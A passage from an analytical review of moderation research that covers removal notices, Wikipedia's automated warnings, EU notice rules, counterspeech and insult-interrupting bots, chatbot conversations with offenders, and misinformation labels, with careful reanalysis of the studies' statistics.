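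The share of posts that moderators removed did not change in either community, which could mean that readers do not learn the rules from other people's mistakes. The r/science result is weak evidence for this, because the data contain only 2,453 new submissions for about 181,000 users, so hardly anyone there had a submission for moderators to remove. The r/AskReddit result is more informative, though it cannot show whether people learned the one rule they had read about and kept breaking others. According to Alsup, the Florida researchers did find signs that users learned from other people's removals.

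Jhaver, Rathi and Saha had also hoped to compare bots with human moderators, but could not because bots wrote all the explanations in r/AskReddit and people wrote all those in r/science.

### How fair people think software is

Survey experiments can vary the sender while keeping everything else the same. In an April 2020 experiment reported in *Common sense or censorship*, Gonçalves, Weber and colleagues (2021) showed 2,870 people in the United States, the Netherlands and Portugal a post containing either profanity or hate speech, and a notice that a moderator had removed it. The moderator was either a member of staff, called John in the American version, or an algorithm called ModerHate. Some notices said only that the post broke the rules, some linked to the community guidelines, and others gave the specific reason.

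People rated the human and the algorithm as equally fair, legitimate and trustworthy. When the notice gave no further information, they rated the algorithm as slightly more transparent (4.90 out of 7, against 4.66). That difference disappeared when the notice gave a specific reason. The type of content removed mattered far more. In each country, people rated removing hate speech as 0.80 to 1.24 points fairer than removing profanity.

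Giving a specific reason made the process seem more transparent but no fairer. Compared with giving no information, linking to the guidelines lowered the perceived fairness of an algorithm's decision by about 0.28 points but made almost no difference to that of a human's. Users may take the link to mean that they should work out what they did wrong, even though the moderator supposedly knows.

Vague notices also trouble people who work on moderation. One participant in *Content Moderation Futures* (2025) complained that TikTok tells users only "This content was removed because of a Community Guidelines violation", and that users who appeal do not know what happens next.

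The participants in the experiment by Gonçalves and colleagues were bystanders, and people are probably more tolerant of a removal when the post is somebody else's. The algorithm was also right every time, since the posts did contain profanity or hate speech. Earlier research that Gonçalves and colleagues cite suggests that people judge algorithms more harshly than they judge humans for the same mistake, so a wrongly flagged user might resent a bot more than this experiment implies. Attitudes to software may also have changed since 2020, now that many people use AI every day.

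### Wikipedia's warnings to newcomers

Wikipedia shows what may happen when automated corrections reach people who meant well. Almost anyone can edit it, and other editors can undo ("revert") an edit. Volunteers built bots and semi-automated tools to revert vandalism faster and send a ready-made warning to whoever made the edit. By 2012, one bot, ClueBot NG, was reverting more than 40,000 acts of vandalism a month, typically within five seconds.

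By mid-2008, 75% of new Wikipedia users were getting their first message from an automated or semi-automated tool, according to *The Rise and Decline of an Open Collaboration System* (Halfaker, Geiger and colleagues, 2012). Around the same time, the number of active editors began to decline, after peaking at 56,400 in March 2007.

Halfaker and colleagues argue that the two developments are connected. They identified "desirable newcomers", whose first edits suggested that they were trying to help, and counted them as staying if they edited again between two and six months later. Desirable newcomers made up a steady share of arrivals, so a decline in the quality of newcomers does not explain the loss. But other editors rejected desirable newcomers' work increasingly often, and fewer of them stayed. Those whose work was rejected were less likely to stay, especially when the rejecting editor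 had used one of the tools.

This is good evidence that Wikipedia was losing people it should have kept, but weaker evidence that the warnings drove them away. The tool reverted the edit and sent the warning together, so their effects are as hard to separate as those of deletion and warning on Facebook. Halfaker, Song and colleagues found evidence in *NICE* that reverts discourage contributors. Wikipedia was also becoming more complete and its rules stricter, which would have made it harder for beginners to add something acceptable. Many of the corrections may also have been right, since a well-meant edit can still be bad.

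### Testing friendlier templates

Geiger, Halfaker and colleagues (2012), in *Defense Mechanism or Socialization Tactic?*, tested whether better wording would help. The standard warning told people that an edit "appears to be unconstructive" and gave them things to do, such as practising in the "sandbox", a page for test edits. For about two weeks in 2011, Wikipedia's templates randomly inserted one of three messages:

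- the standard warning
- a friendlier version in which the sender gave their username, took responsibility for the revert and invited questions, followed by the usual instructions
- a friendly version without the instructions

The tools sent these messages to 4,512 users, but only 2,451 opened them within a month, so nearly half of the users could not have learned from the corrections in that time. The researchers analysed only the users who had opened them. This should not bias the comparison much, because everyone saw the same "You have new messages" banner before reading the wording.

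The friendly message without instructions made registered users more likely to contact the person who had reverted them. It had almost no such effect on unregistered users, who made up most of the sample. Over the next three days, the friendly message with instructions reduced the number of article edits by people who had made few recently, and increased it among those who had made more than three or four. It also made people less likely to keep editing at all, though this effect was smaller if it was the first message they had received.

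Geiger and colleagues expected friendlier wording to deter people less, so that more of them would receive another warning. They found no such difference between the messages, but this is only weak evidence that friendlier wording deters people equally well, because the estimates are imprecise. For registered users who had received messages before, the data are compatible with anything from the friendlier message without instructions reducing the odds of another warning by about 40% to it making them two and a half times as high.

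The paper's summary describes the personalised messages as "much more successful across a variety of outcome metrics", which overstates these results. Their clearest benefit was that some people wrote back. Replies are valuable because a user who asks what went wrong may learn the rule or point out a mistake, but they are not the same as retaining newcomers or improving their edits. Of the two friendly messages, only the one without instructions said that "people like you and me" write Wikipedia, so a sense of belonging might explain part of its effect.

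The instructions had little effect. Only 16 of 2,445 users went on to edit the sandbox, and the rate was still only about 1% among those who got the standard warning. Users whose work has just been removed may not want to make practice edits.

Newcomers may respond better to encouragement than to any warning. *Does Positive Reinforcement Work?* (Lambert, Saha and Chandrasekharan, 2025) compared Reddit users who had received many upvotes or a paid award with similar users who had not. Afterwards, the praised users posted about 2% more per day and had about 2% fewer removals per day. Among highly upvoted users, newcomers improved most. The researchers did not assign the praise at random, and people whose posts win votes may already be learning how a community works. Praise cannot replace a correction when someone has just posted an insult, but a community that contacts newcomers only to reject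 their posts misses the chance to encourage them.

### What European law requires a notice to say

Article 17 of the Digital Services Act requires a platform to give users a "clear and specific" statement of reasons when it removes a post, reduces its visibility, cuts off payments or suspends an account because content is illegal or breaks the platform's rules. The user must receive the statement by the date the restriction takes effect. Article 17 does not apply to a reconsideration prompt, because the prompt does not restrict anything.

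The statement must include:

- what the platform has done and, where relevant, for how long and in which countries
- the facts behind the decision, including whether somebody reported the content or the platform found it on its own initiative
- whether the platform used automated means to detect the content or to take the decision
- the law or rule in question, with an explanation of why the content breaks it
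- how to contest the decision, through the platform's complaints system, an out-of-court dispute body or the courts

Platforms need not send statements in some cases, such as when the content is deceptive, high-volume commercial content or when they do not have the user's contact details.

A bare reference to "Community Guidelines" would not satisfy these requirements, and the experiment by Gonçalves and colleagues suggests that users would lose little if it were dropped. The same experiment gives some reason to think that disclosing automation does not make a platform seem less fair, at least when the software is right. The details matter more when the software is wrong, because a user who knows which rule it applied can explain why that rule does not fit.

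However, the list makes the notice long, and long messages were associated with more resistance on Reddit. If length itself is the problem, platforms could put the specific reason in the first line and the procedural details underneath. Researchers in Europe could not lawfully withhold the reason from a control group, but they could randomly vary the order and tone of the notice.

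## Replies and conversations from bots

Replying to a post does not restrict it, so European law does not dictate the reply's wording. Anyone can reply, so researchers can test public replies without a platform's help. Most of the trials below took place on Twitter between 2015 and 2022. The senders usually posed as ordinary users, so the results may not apply to bots that identify themselves as bots or speak for the platform.

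### Does it matter who seems to be speaking?

Munger (2016), in *Tweetment Effects on the Tweeted*, tested whether criticism works better when it seems to come from somebody like the offender. His 242 subjects were white men who had tweeted a slur against black people at another user and who regularly used offensive language. Within a day, most of them got a reply from an account Munger controlled, which read "Hey man, just remember that there are real people who are hurt". The account appeared to belong to either a white man or a black man, and had either no more than 10 followers or at least 500. A control group of 51 got no reply.

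Only the white account with many followers had a clear effect. Compared with the control group, the 50 men it addressed used the slur an average of 0.26 fewer times a day over the first week after the reply, 0.16 fewer over the first two weeks and 0.11 fewer over the first month. The month's total was 186 fewer uses among the 50 men, and roughly half of that reduction came in the first week (about 1.8 fewer uses per man). After two months there was no detectable effect.

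This is better evidence that one kind of account worked than that the sender's identity made the difference. Slur use also fell in the other three groups, by smaller amounts that could be due to chance, and groups of about 50 are too small to distinguish a moderate effect from a weak one. Munger also assumed that men whose later tweets he could not collect had stopped using the slur. This favours the popular white account, because 18% of the men it criticised dropped out, compared with 4% of those criticised by the popular black account. The results were similar but slightly smaller when he instead assumed that these men had not changed.

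There were also signs of backlash. Around 30% of the men answered the criticism, some with more slurs, and the answers were about equally hostile whether the account looked black or white. Among the 84 men who showed their real name or face, no account reduced slur use, and the black account with few followers increased it by 0.28 uses a day in the first week. That subgroup had only about 17 men per condition, and Munger had predicted that it would respond best, so the increase needs replication. Still, it fits reactance theory's prediction that people most resent correction from somebody who seems to have no right to interfere.

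Munger called his accounts "bots", but he checked each man's profile by hand, and only three people accused the accounts of being automated. An automated moderator could not easily copy the method, because it would have to guess each user's race and then pose as someone of the same race.

### Empathy, disapproval and warnings

Later trials of counterspeech (replies that challenge hateful posts without removing them) focused on what the reply should say. Hangartner, Gennaro and colleagues (2021), in *Empathy-based counterspeech can reduce racist hate speech*, randomly assigned 1,350 Twitter users who had posted xenophobic or racist messages to receive one of three kinds of reply or none. Replies that appealed to empathy increased deletions of the original message by 0.2 standard deviations and reduced new xenophobic posts over four weeks by 0.1 standard deviations. Humour and warnings about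 consequences had no consistent effect.

Some of the same researchers then tested different ways of appealing to empathy. *Counterspeech encouraging users to adopt the perspective of minority groups* (Gennaro, Derksen and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial with 2,102 users between November 2021 and January 2022. One reply asked users to imagine being a member of the group they had attacked. Another began, "Think about the last time someone attacked you on Twitter", and compared that experience with the target's. A third described the hurt that such tweets had caused a friend or colleague. A fourth only expressed disapproval, and a control group got no reply. The table combines the results for the first three replies.

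| | No reply | Disapproval | Another person's perspective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted the xenophobic tweet | 5.1% | 6.6% | 8.7% |
| Xenophobic share of tweets in the next four weeks | 0.6% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| Average likes on the original tweet | 1.98 | 1.50 | 0.91 |

After correction for the number of tests, only the increase in deletions in the last column was statistically significant, at about 36 extra deletions per 1,000 replies. The share of later tweets that were xenophobic halved in both groups that got replies, but such tweets were so rare that chance could explain the difference. The estimated effect of the perspective replies on this share, 0.08 standard deviations, is close to the 0.1 in the earlier trial. The second trial therefore doesn't contradict the first, but it leaves the effect on later conduct uncertain.

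The fall in likes, if real, may mean that the replies also affect readers, since a visible objection could make them reluctant to endorse a hateful tweet. Gennaro and colleagues counted deleted tweets as having no likes, which lowers the average, but deleting an extra 3.6% of tweets could hardly halve it unless users mostly deleted popular ones.

Of 418 answers to the researchers' accounts, 180 repeated the xenophobic point or attacked the account, and only 13 were apologetic. The researchers' replies still increased deletions, and there was no sign of more xenophobia in the following month, although someone reading the threads would probably conclude that the replies had backfired.

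Threats of suspension can also reduce hateful language, though briefly. *Short of Suspension*, by Yildirim, Nagler and colleagues, reports the full results of the warning experiment that New York University summarised in 2021. In 2020, the researchers identified 27 Twitter accounts that had just been suspended and 4,327 of their followers who had used hateful terms in at least 3% of recent tweets. They sent most of these followers a single warning from accounts that had about 100 followers each. Hateful tweets had made up about 7% of the average user's tweets, and a warning reduced that share by 0.7 percentage points over the next week, a relative fall of 10%. For somebody who tweeted eight times a day, that is about 0.4 fewer hateful tweets in the week. The researchers found no effect over a month.

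The six versions of the warning worked about equally well. The one designed to make the sender seem legitimate did best, with a fall of perhaps 15–20%, and those that stressed the cost of losing an account did worst. If fear of punishment explained the effect, the ranking should have been the opposite, so Yildirim and colleagues suggest that the warnings may just have made people think about their language. The differences between versions were too small to settle this.

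Hangartner and colleagues' warnings may have failed because the users who received them had less reason to believe them. Everyone in the suspension trial followed an account that Twitter had just suspended, which made the threat credible. That trial was also three times larger, so it was better able to detect a small effect.

Yildirim and colleagues found no sign of backlash in any version or period, but cautioned that an official warning from Twitter might provoke one. Users might fear the company that controls their account in a way they need not fear a stranger. The Facebook deletion study is somewhat reassuring, though, because violations fell there.

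The Twitter trials also share a measurement problem. Both Munger and Yildirim et al. counted words from fixed lists, so a user who found another way to be hateful could appear to have improved. Munger partly addressed this by counting other anti-black terms, which made little difference to the results.

*Collective moderation of hate, toxicity, and extremity in online discussions* analyses more than 130,000 ordinary discussions on German Twitter over four years from 2015. Hate and toxicity were lowest after replies that stated a plain opinion without insults, even if the opinion contained no facts. Sarcasm was also associated with improvement, especially when organised extremist groups were present. These replies were not assigned at random, and people may choose to state a calm opinion in discussions that are already calm. The researchers used matching to reduce this problem, but matching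 cannot remove it entirely.

### A polite correction that made things worse

The clearest backlash came from correcting facts. In *Perverse Downstream Consequences of Debunking*, Mosleh, Martel and colleagues (2021) replied with corrections to 2,000 Twitter users who had shared false political news. According to the University of Exeter, where Mosleh worked, the users had a mix of political views, and the replies were polite and linked to solid evidence. MIT News quotes Mosleh as saying that corrected users then retweeted news that was "significantly lower in quality and higher in partisan slant", with more toxic language. "Significantly" here means that the change was unlikely to be due to chance, not that it was large.

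The researchers measured what people shared after the correction, not whether they still believed the first story, so the result does not support the old backfire effect. A user could accept the correction and still look for something to share that hurt the other side.

Mosleh and colleagues offer two explanations. The correction may have made people defensive, or it may have shifted their attention from accuracy to social concerns. The effect on quality was greater for retweets than for users' own tweets, which fits the second explanation better. Retweeting takes only a moment, so it should depend heavily on what the user is thinking about at the time. But an irritated user might also retweet partisan links in defiance, so the comparison doesn't rule out the first explanation.

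This trial may have found harm when most of the others did not because its replies criticised something different. Someone told that a slur hurts people can treat it as a lapse in manners, whereas someone told in public that a political story is false may feel that a stranger has called them a fool or a liar on behalf of a rival party. Another reason could be that Mosleh and colleagues measured more kinds of behaviour. Munger counted slurs and Yildirim and colleagues counted hateful words, which were what their replies had criticised, so they would not have noticed if people had started sharing worse news or become ruder in other ways. Backlash may therefore be more common than the trials of hateful language suggest.

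### A bot that interrupted insults

Hemphill, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the rate of personal insults in social media with bystander bots*, automated the whole process on Reddit. Their results appeared in June 2026, but the data come from November 2019 to April 2020. A classifier checked new comments for personal insults. When it found one by a user in the treatment group, the bot posted one of 35 prepared replies, chosen at random. The bot accounts had ordinary usernames, and the researchers also posted harmless comments from them by hand to make them look like real people.

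The trial had 21,048 users in the control group. The table of group sizes lists 2,708 users who got a reply, but the text gives 2,955. Hemphill and colleagues say in their summary that automated replies can reduce the rate of insults, but their tables give little support to this.

Users who got a reply were no less likely than the control group to insult someone again in the following week (odds ratio 1.013, where 1 means no difference). They posted an average of about 1.22 insults that week, compared with 1.14 in the control group, and all seven kinds of reply had a higher average than the control group. This does not prove that the replies did harm, because a few people posted dozens of insults and could have raised an average by chance. But effective replies would normally lower the average.

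The claim of a benefit comes from a more complicated model of the number of insults, which seems to cover only people who posted at least one more. In this model, the effect of a reply depends on *p*, the percentage of the user's comments in the previous month that were insults:

insults with a reply ÷ insults without one = 1.064 × 0.987^*p*

For somebody with almost no earlier insults, the ratio is 1.064, so a reply went with about 6% more insults. Each extra percentage point of earlier insults multiplies the ratio by 0.987. The two effects cancel when

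*p* = ln(1.064) ÷ −ln(0.987) ≈ 4.7

So the replies were associated with more insults from people below about 5% and fewer from people above it. The model predicts about 7% fewer insults at 10% and about 18% fewer at 20%. These figures assume that the model uses percentage points. If it used a fraction from 0 to 1, no user could reach the point where the association reverses, and the replies would have been associated with more insults from everyone.

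Even the drop in insults among frequent offenders may only reflect less commenting. Another of the paper's models predicts the share of a user's comments that are insults. If 10% of a user's earlier comments were insults, it predicts a share of about 2.9% the next week without a reply and 3.2% with one. Fewer insults but a higher share of insults would mean that these users wrote fewer comments overall. Hemphill and colleagues acknowledge that frequent offenders may have become less active without becoming less antisocial, though they found no difference in commenting between the two groups as a whole.

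The conclusions about particular replies have a similar problem. The paper's text reports that "appreciate" and "confront" replies reduced the number of insults, memes increased it, and the other replies made no significant difference. These conclusions account for how each reply's effect changed with a user's record, but not for the effect's starting point. The next table combines the two for a mild and a frequent offender.

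| Kind of reply | Example | Insults if 1% of earlier comments were insults | Insults if 10% were |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appreciate | "I love this sub when we stay friendly." | 25% more | 22% fewer |
| Confront | "Just stop with the insults already." | 6% more | 22% fewer |
| Smooth | "Hey man, do you need a hug?" | 33% more | 33% more |
| Meme | A joke image about staying calm | 1% more | 21% more |
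| Compromise | "Can't we agree to disagree?" | 12% fewer | 8% fewer |
| Avoid | "Move it along folks, nothing to see here." | 3% fewer | 6% fewer |
| Apologise | "I'm sorry this conversation got so dark." | 1% fewer | No change |

The figures for "avoid" and "apologise" replies are indistinguishable from no effect. "Smooth" and "compromise" replies had statistically significant effects on the number of insults, but these are not discussed in the text. Hemphill and colleagues recommend against compromise, although it was the only kind of reply with a significant reduction for mild offenders. Among frequent offenders, however, compromise was associated with a higher *share* of insults and "smooth" replies with a lower share, the reverse of the pattern in the counts.

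Appreciation was the only strategy with significant reductions in both measures among frequent offenders, so the researchers call it the best. Among mild offenders, it seems to have worsened both measures. Only 269 people got an appreciative reply, and if they were typical, about 100 of them posted another insult and were included in the model of counts. With seven strategies and several outcomes, some striking results would probably appear by chance. The researchers say they did not aim to formally test hypotheses about individual strategies, so a platform should not choose its wording from this table.

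Other Reddit users voted most favourably on the memes and the "avoid" replies. Judging a bot by those votes would therefore have favoured jokes, even though jokes were associated with more insults from frequent offenders.

Some replies must also have gone to people who had insulted nobody. In a test on 547 comments, the machine-learning part of the classifier wrongly flagged about 8% of the harmless ones, which is a high rate when most comments are harmless. The researchers added a grammatical rule requiring an insulting word to be linked to "you", which should have removed many of these errors. Any that remained could help explain the poor results among mild offenders, since people wrongly told to calm down have reason to be annoyed.

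### Private conversations with a chatbot

Unlike a single prepared message, a chatbot can answer a user's objections, and do so in private, where the user has no audience to impress. In *Taming toxic talk*, Foote, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested this approach in seven Reddit communities between August 2023 and April 2024, with help from the communities' moderators.

The researchers invited people whose comments had just been removed in moderation, if Perspective, a widely used classifier, also gave the removed comment a high toxicity score. Of the 7,393 people invited, 893 agreed. The researchers randomly assigned them to talk with a chatbot or to a control group that had no conversation. Nobody was paid, and the chatbot identified itself as a bot designed by university researchers. This makes the trial a better guide to what a platform could do than the trials in which bots impersonated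 users.

The 553 conversations took place in two waves. In the first, the bot quoted the removed comment and asked, "Why do you think you wrote that?" One version of the bot then tried to explain why the comment was inappropriate, another told stories about the harm toxic comments do, and a third appealed to the community's rules and norms. Many users became defensive and found the bot condescending. One asked, "The actual purpose of this bot is to piss me off, right?"

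For the second wave, the researchers told the bot to be casual and to avoid judging people or discussing the removed comment. It opened by asking either what makes an online conversation productive or whether the user had ever behaved online in a way they weren't proud of.

| | First wave: the removed comment | Second wave: online behaviour in general |
|---|---|---|
| People invited | 1,995 | 5,398 |
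| Agreed to take part | 20% | 9% |
| Conversations with hostility | 29% | 11% |
| Conversations with self-reflection | 12% | 34% |

The gentler approach looks much better, but the researchers did not randomly assign people to the two waves. They changed the invitation, the opening question and the bot's instructions together, and the underlying model also changed during the trial. The people who agreed to talk may also have differed, because an invitation to discuss a removed comment probably attracts more people who want to argue than a vague invitation to talk about Reddit does.

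The lower response rate also cancels much of the apparent gain. About nine in ten users answered the opening question in the first wave, compared with about three-quarters in the second. If everyone who agreed had been offered a conversation, 1,000 invitations would have led to about 21 reflective conversations with the first approach and 23 with the second. Hostile conversations would have fallen from about 51 to 8. On these figures, the second approach mainly avoided quarrels and did not persuade many more people to examine their behaviour.

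The typical conversation was short, with three messages from each side over about 21 minutes, but some users described loneliness, or an upbringing that had taught them always to hit back. Others moved from excusing their comment to admitting that they should not have written it. One user who had insulted somebody's nationality accepted the bot's offer of advice on disagreeing more constructively. The bots replied calmly to abuse, and users trying to provoke a reaction tended to lose interest.

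### Why the conversations did not change measured behaviour

Foote and colleagues tracked users' behaviour for four weeks after their comment was removed. They measured the average toxicity of users' comments, the share that scored as toxic, further removals, and activity in the community and across Reddit. In the second wave they also measured suspensions. The chatbot groups did not differ significantly from the control groups on any of these measures, so there was no evidence of improvement, backlash or withdrawal.

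The trial cannot rule out a modest effect in either direction. In the first wave, users who had a chatbot were 2 percentage points less likely to have another comment removed, but the true effect could be anything from a 13-point decrease to an 8-point increase. In the second wave, the estimate was almost exactly zero, with a range of about 8 points either way. Twitter's reconsideration prompt reduced the share of users who wrote a second flagged reply by 1.6 points, and a trial of 893 people could easily miss an effect that small.

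The comparison also measures only what a conversation adds to other corrections. Everyone in the control group had lost a comment too, and the first-wave invitation told them that an algorithm had flagged it as toxic. If that made some of them reconsider, the chatbot's measured effect would be smaller than in a comparison with people who had received no correction.

Foote and colleagues discuss several reasons why promising conversations with the bot might not lead to better behaviour. Users may have said what they thought the researchers wanted to hear, which is plausible because the bot had told them who designed it and apologising takes little effort. They may also have meant what they said but failed to act on it. Many already called their own comments toxic, so lack of awareness was not the problem. A conversation that ends within half an hour also doesn't help in a quarrel a week later,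 whereas a prompt appears just as the user is about to post.

The researchers find a third explanation compelling, that the people who had good conversations seldom posted toxic comments anyway and so had little room to improve. In support, they report that users with a more toxic history were more likely to have a hostile conversation. The paper gives the difference in probability between users one standard deviation below and above the average as 0.801, but that number appears to be a rescaled coefficient. The original coefficient, 0.321, implies a difference of only about 7 or 8 percentage points. The explanation also depends on a link between a less toxic history and a *reflective* conversation, which was not statistically significant.

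The participants as a whole also had plenty of room to improve. Roughly 60–70% of the control group had another comment removed within four weeks, so most were not people who would have had a comment removed only once, though some of the later removals may have had nothing to do with toxicity.

Good and bad reactions might instead have cancelled each other out. Foote and colleagues checked whether users who had reflective conversations later behaved differently from those who had hostile ones, and found no significant difference. This makes cancellation less likely but doesn't rule it out, because the comparison was small and the two groups already differed before they talked to the bot. Users might also have improved in ways that nobody measured and that toxicity scores would miss, such as by being more helpful, but this wouldn't meet a platform's goal of reducing abuse.

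The selection of users may also have contributed. To avoid including innocent people, the researchers invited only users whose comments had been removed and had scored high for toxicity. Yet their random sample of ten qualifying comments includes a complaint about stupid politicians and what seems to be a joke about teaching a pet to swear. Several users protested that the bot did not understand the context of their comment, and some of them were probably right. Someone who only swore in a joke has little to gain from a conversation about how to behave better.

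### What AI-written replies might add

The bots in this trial used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are now several generations old. Newer models might argue more persuasively, notice jokes more often and sound less condescending. Foote and colleagues cite experiments in which short conversations with chatbots changed people's political attitudes and reduced belief in conspiracy theories. But those experiments mostly involved paid volunteers who reported their own opinions, and the Reddit trial shows that people can be willing to agree in conversation without changing how they behave. If users already know they are being abusive, a more eloquent explanation may not help much.

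Better models could help more with public replies, because the public trials above used replies that people had written in advance and senders could adapt very little. Hemphill and colleagues' bot might offer a hug to somebody furious about a war, or tell two friends teasing each other to stop fighting. An AI-written reply could address the actual argument. In the cycle-lane thread, for example, it could acknowledge the man's worry about slower buses and ask him to leave out "moron". The researchers suggest that choosing replies to fit the conversation would work better than choosing them at random.

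A fair test would randomly assign insulting comments to get an AI-written reply, a stock reply or no reply, and would tell some recipients that the sender was a bot. This would show whether tailoring the reply helps, and whether it still helps when people are told a bot sent it. Testing disclosure matters because a platform that secretly ran thousands of bots posing as bystanders would risk losing its users' trust if they found out.

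Foote and colleagues also suggest going beyond a single conversation, such as by asking users for a commitment and following up on it, or by letting people who engage in good faith reverse a ban. The chance to reverse a ban would give frequent offenders a reason to take part, much as Meta encourages users to take its courses by letting them erase a strike. It would also give them a reason to fake remorse, which a chatbot may be poor at detecting. A platform could address this by reinstating the ban if the user broke the rules again.

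## Warning labels and warning pages

A warning label is as public as a bot's reply, but the platform attaches it to the post itself. Readers may believe or share the post less, and its author may delete it or write differently afterwards. Either effect can occur without the other. Most of the research concerns false or misleading news, so it is only a rough guide to what would happen if a platform labelled the insult in the cycle-lane thread.

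### What readers believe and share

In *Misinformation warning labels are widely effective*, Martel and Rand (2023) reviewed the experiments on readers. They concluded that labels generally reduce belief in false posts and their spread among people of either party, though the size of the effect depends on the label's design and the post's content.

In *Fact-checker warning labels are effective even for those who distrust fact-checkers*, Martel and Rand (2024) tested whether labels fail with people who distrust the fact-checkers behind them. They ran 21 experiments with 14,133 Americans. Participants saw true and false news posts, and a randomly chosen group saw warnings on most of the false ones. In ten experiments participants judged whether each post was accurate, and in the other eleven they said whether they would share it. The table shows how much the warnings reduced belief and sharing,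 according to the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *Online Fact-Checker Labels Work* (2024).

| | All participants | Participants with low trust in fact-checkers |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in labelled false posts | 27.6% lower | 12.9% lower |
| Willingness to share them | 24.6% lower | 16.7% lower |

Distrust of fact-checkers roughly halved the labels' effect on belief but cut their effect on sharing by only about a third. Martel and Rand suggest reputation as one reason, since people who think fact-checkers are biased may still not want friends to see them sharing a story marked as false. Rand told MIT's Sloan School of Management that the team had seen no backfire even among the least trusting participants, which is consistent with the failed replications described earlier.

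People in these experiments only said what they would share, but X measured real behaviour in a randomised test of Community Notes, its system for attaching volunteers' notes to misleading posts. Users who saw the notes were 25–34% less likely to like or share the posts, according to a review by Mohammadi, Chinichian and colleagues (2025), *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X*.

A label from an automated moderator may be less effective than one from a person, though the evidence is mixed. *Does the Source of a Warning Matter?* (2024) cites a 2020 experiment in which warnings attributed to fact-checkers deterred sharing more than warnings attributed to AI, the news media or the public. Research cited in *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?* (2025) found that readers, regardless of their politics, trust a note that explains the problem more than a bare flag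 such as "Checked by fact-checkers".

Some platforms put a warning in front of a post, so that readers must click through to see it. A low click rate can make the warning look more effective than it is. Before the 2020 American election, Rand told Quartz that people click on very little in a Facebook feed anyway, so a warning would not necessarily be a success if only 5% clicked through to a piece of misinformation. A better test is to compare the click rate with that of similar posts that have no warning. Prompts that appear when somebody presses "share" need the same kind of comparison.

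### When unlabelled posts look checked

Labelling some false posts could make unlabelled false posts more believable. Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020), in *The Implied Truth Effect*, showed that this can happen even if readers reason correctly.

Suppose that 50 of 100 headlines are false. Fact-checkers examine half of the headlines, chosen at random, and label the 25 false ones they find. Of the 75 unlabelled headlines, 50 are true, so a reader who knows all this should raise their estimate that an unlabelled headline is true from 50% to 67%. That estimate is right on average, but it leads the reader to put more trust in the 25 unchecked false headlines. If the fact-checkers also marked the headlines they found to be true, only unchecked headlines would be unlabelled, and the estimate would return to 50%.

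Pennycook and colleagues then tested for the effect in two experiments. The first, with 5,271 people, put Facebook's small "disputed" tag on half the false headlines. On an accuracy scale from 0 to 1, the tags lowered ratings of tagged headlines by about 0.03 and raised ratings of untagged ones by about 0.01. Of the participants asked about the untagged headlines, 21.5% thought somebody had verified them.

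The second experiment, with 1,568 people, put the word "FALSE" in red across the picture on three-quarters of the false headlines. The table shows how often people said they would consider sharing each kind of headline.

| Headline | Group that saw no labels | Group that saw "FALSE" labels |
|---|---|---|
| False, with a label | – | 16.1% |
| False, without a label | 29.8% | 36.2% |
| True, without a label | 40.9% | 44.5% |

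The labels still helped on balance. With three-quarters of the false headlines labelled, willingness to share false headlines fell from 29.8% to about 21%. It fell by 13.7 points for labelled false headlines but rose by 6.4 points for unlabelled ones. At those rates, labelling less than about a third of false headlines would increase overall willingness to share them (6.4 ÷ (6.4 + 13.7) ≈ 32%).

Real labels cover far less than that. In one study that Mohammadi and colleagues cite, 91% of the posts for which volunteers had proposed a Community Note never showed one to the public. However, the break-even point assumes that the effect on unlabelled headlines stays the same size as coverage falls, but the effect should shrink. Pennycook and colleagues told participants that fact-checkers had examined 75% of the headlines. If checkers in the example above examined only ten of the 100 headlines,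 the chance that an unlabelled one was true would rise only from 50% to about 53%. The danger is greatest when readers think a platform checks much more than it does.

A third group saw "TRUE" labels as well as "FALSE" ones. They were less willing to share unlabelled headlines than the group that saw no labels, so the implied truth effect reversed slightly. This remedy would be awkward for rules about conduct, since few people would want a platform to label their comments as polite.

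Labels on AI-generated images can cause the same problem. In two experiments reported in *Labeling AI-generated media online*, labels reduced belief in the images' implied claims by 0.21 and 0.25 standard deviations, and willingness to share them by rather less. But in an experiment in *Unspectacular Feed* (2026), labels also made people more receptive to false claims illustrated with human-made pictures, and more sceptical of true claims illustrated with labelled AI-generated images.

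### Why labelled posts can attract more engagement

*Control-Theoretic Content Moderation* (Tessa, Tardelli and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2021 study by Zannettou in which posts with warning labels got more engagement than posts without them. The labels may not have caused the difference, because a platform has more reason to label a post that many people are likely to see. A startling claim by a famous politician, for example, would spread widely and be labelled even if labels had no effect. The engagement totals also include any likes and shares that a post received before the label appeared.

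*Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on social media* (Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues, 2024) examined 237,677 posts for which volunteers had written Community Notes. The study followed each post over time and matched posts that displayed a note with similar posts that did not. Notes reduced further reposts by 62% in the 12 hours after they appeared. Total reposts alone would suggest that notes increase sharing, since posts with a publicly displayed note got a median of 432 reposts in their first 36 hours, against 258 for posts whose notes stayed hidden.

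Papakyriakopoulos and Goodman found that Twitter's own labels had no overall effect on how people interacted with posts, although labels that gave context or a good explanation could reduce interaction (*That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025)).

More engagement can also be a sign of disapproval. Mohammadi and colleagues report that replies to a post contain 13.2% more anger and 16.0% more moral outrage once a Community Note is visible. Some of that anger is presumably aimed at the post's author, who may feel publicly scolded even if the note's wording is neutral.

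### Do noted authors delete the post?

The best evidence on how authors react also comes from Community Notes, which differ from an automated moderator's labels. Volunteers write the notes, usually with a link to a source, and other volunteers rate them. Software then displays only the notes that people who normally disagree both find helpful. A note carries no strike or suspension. An algorithmic label, such as X's notice that it has limited a post's reach, explains less and comes with a loss of readers. Authors might resent such a label more than a note, or take it more seriously.

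Authors left most posts with a displayed note up, but they deleted 17.3% of them, compared with 9.8% of posts whose notes stayed hidden. Chuai and colleagues (2024) estimate that displaying a note doubles the odds of deletion.

Displayed notes tend to be about more obvious errors, which may explain some of that difference. A study described by the University of Rochester addresses this problem with regression discontinuity, the method used in the Facebook deletion study. It found that users were 32% more likely to delete a post when its note was public than when only the volunteers could see it. If about 10% would have deleted the post anyway, a public note leads to roughly three extra deletions per 100 posts.

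These deletions usually come late. In the 2024 study, half of the displayed notes took more than 18 hours to appear, while the posts typically got half of their first 36 hours' reposts in about six hours. An author who deletes a post the next day has already reached most of the audience, so they lose little reach by deleting it and may only want to end the embarrassment.

### Do they post differently afterwards?

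A 2022 study summarised by Mohammadi and colleagues reported that people posted less after receiving notes but put more thought into what they wrote. X did not extend the notes to the general public until October 2022, so those results probably come from the pilot.

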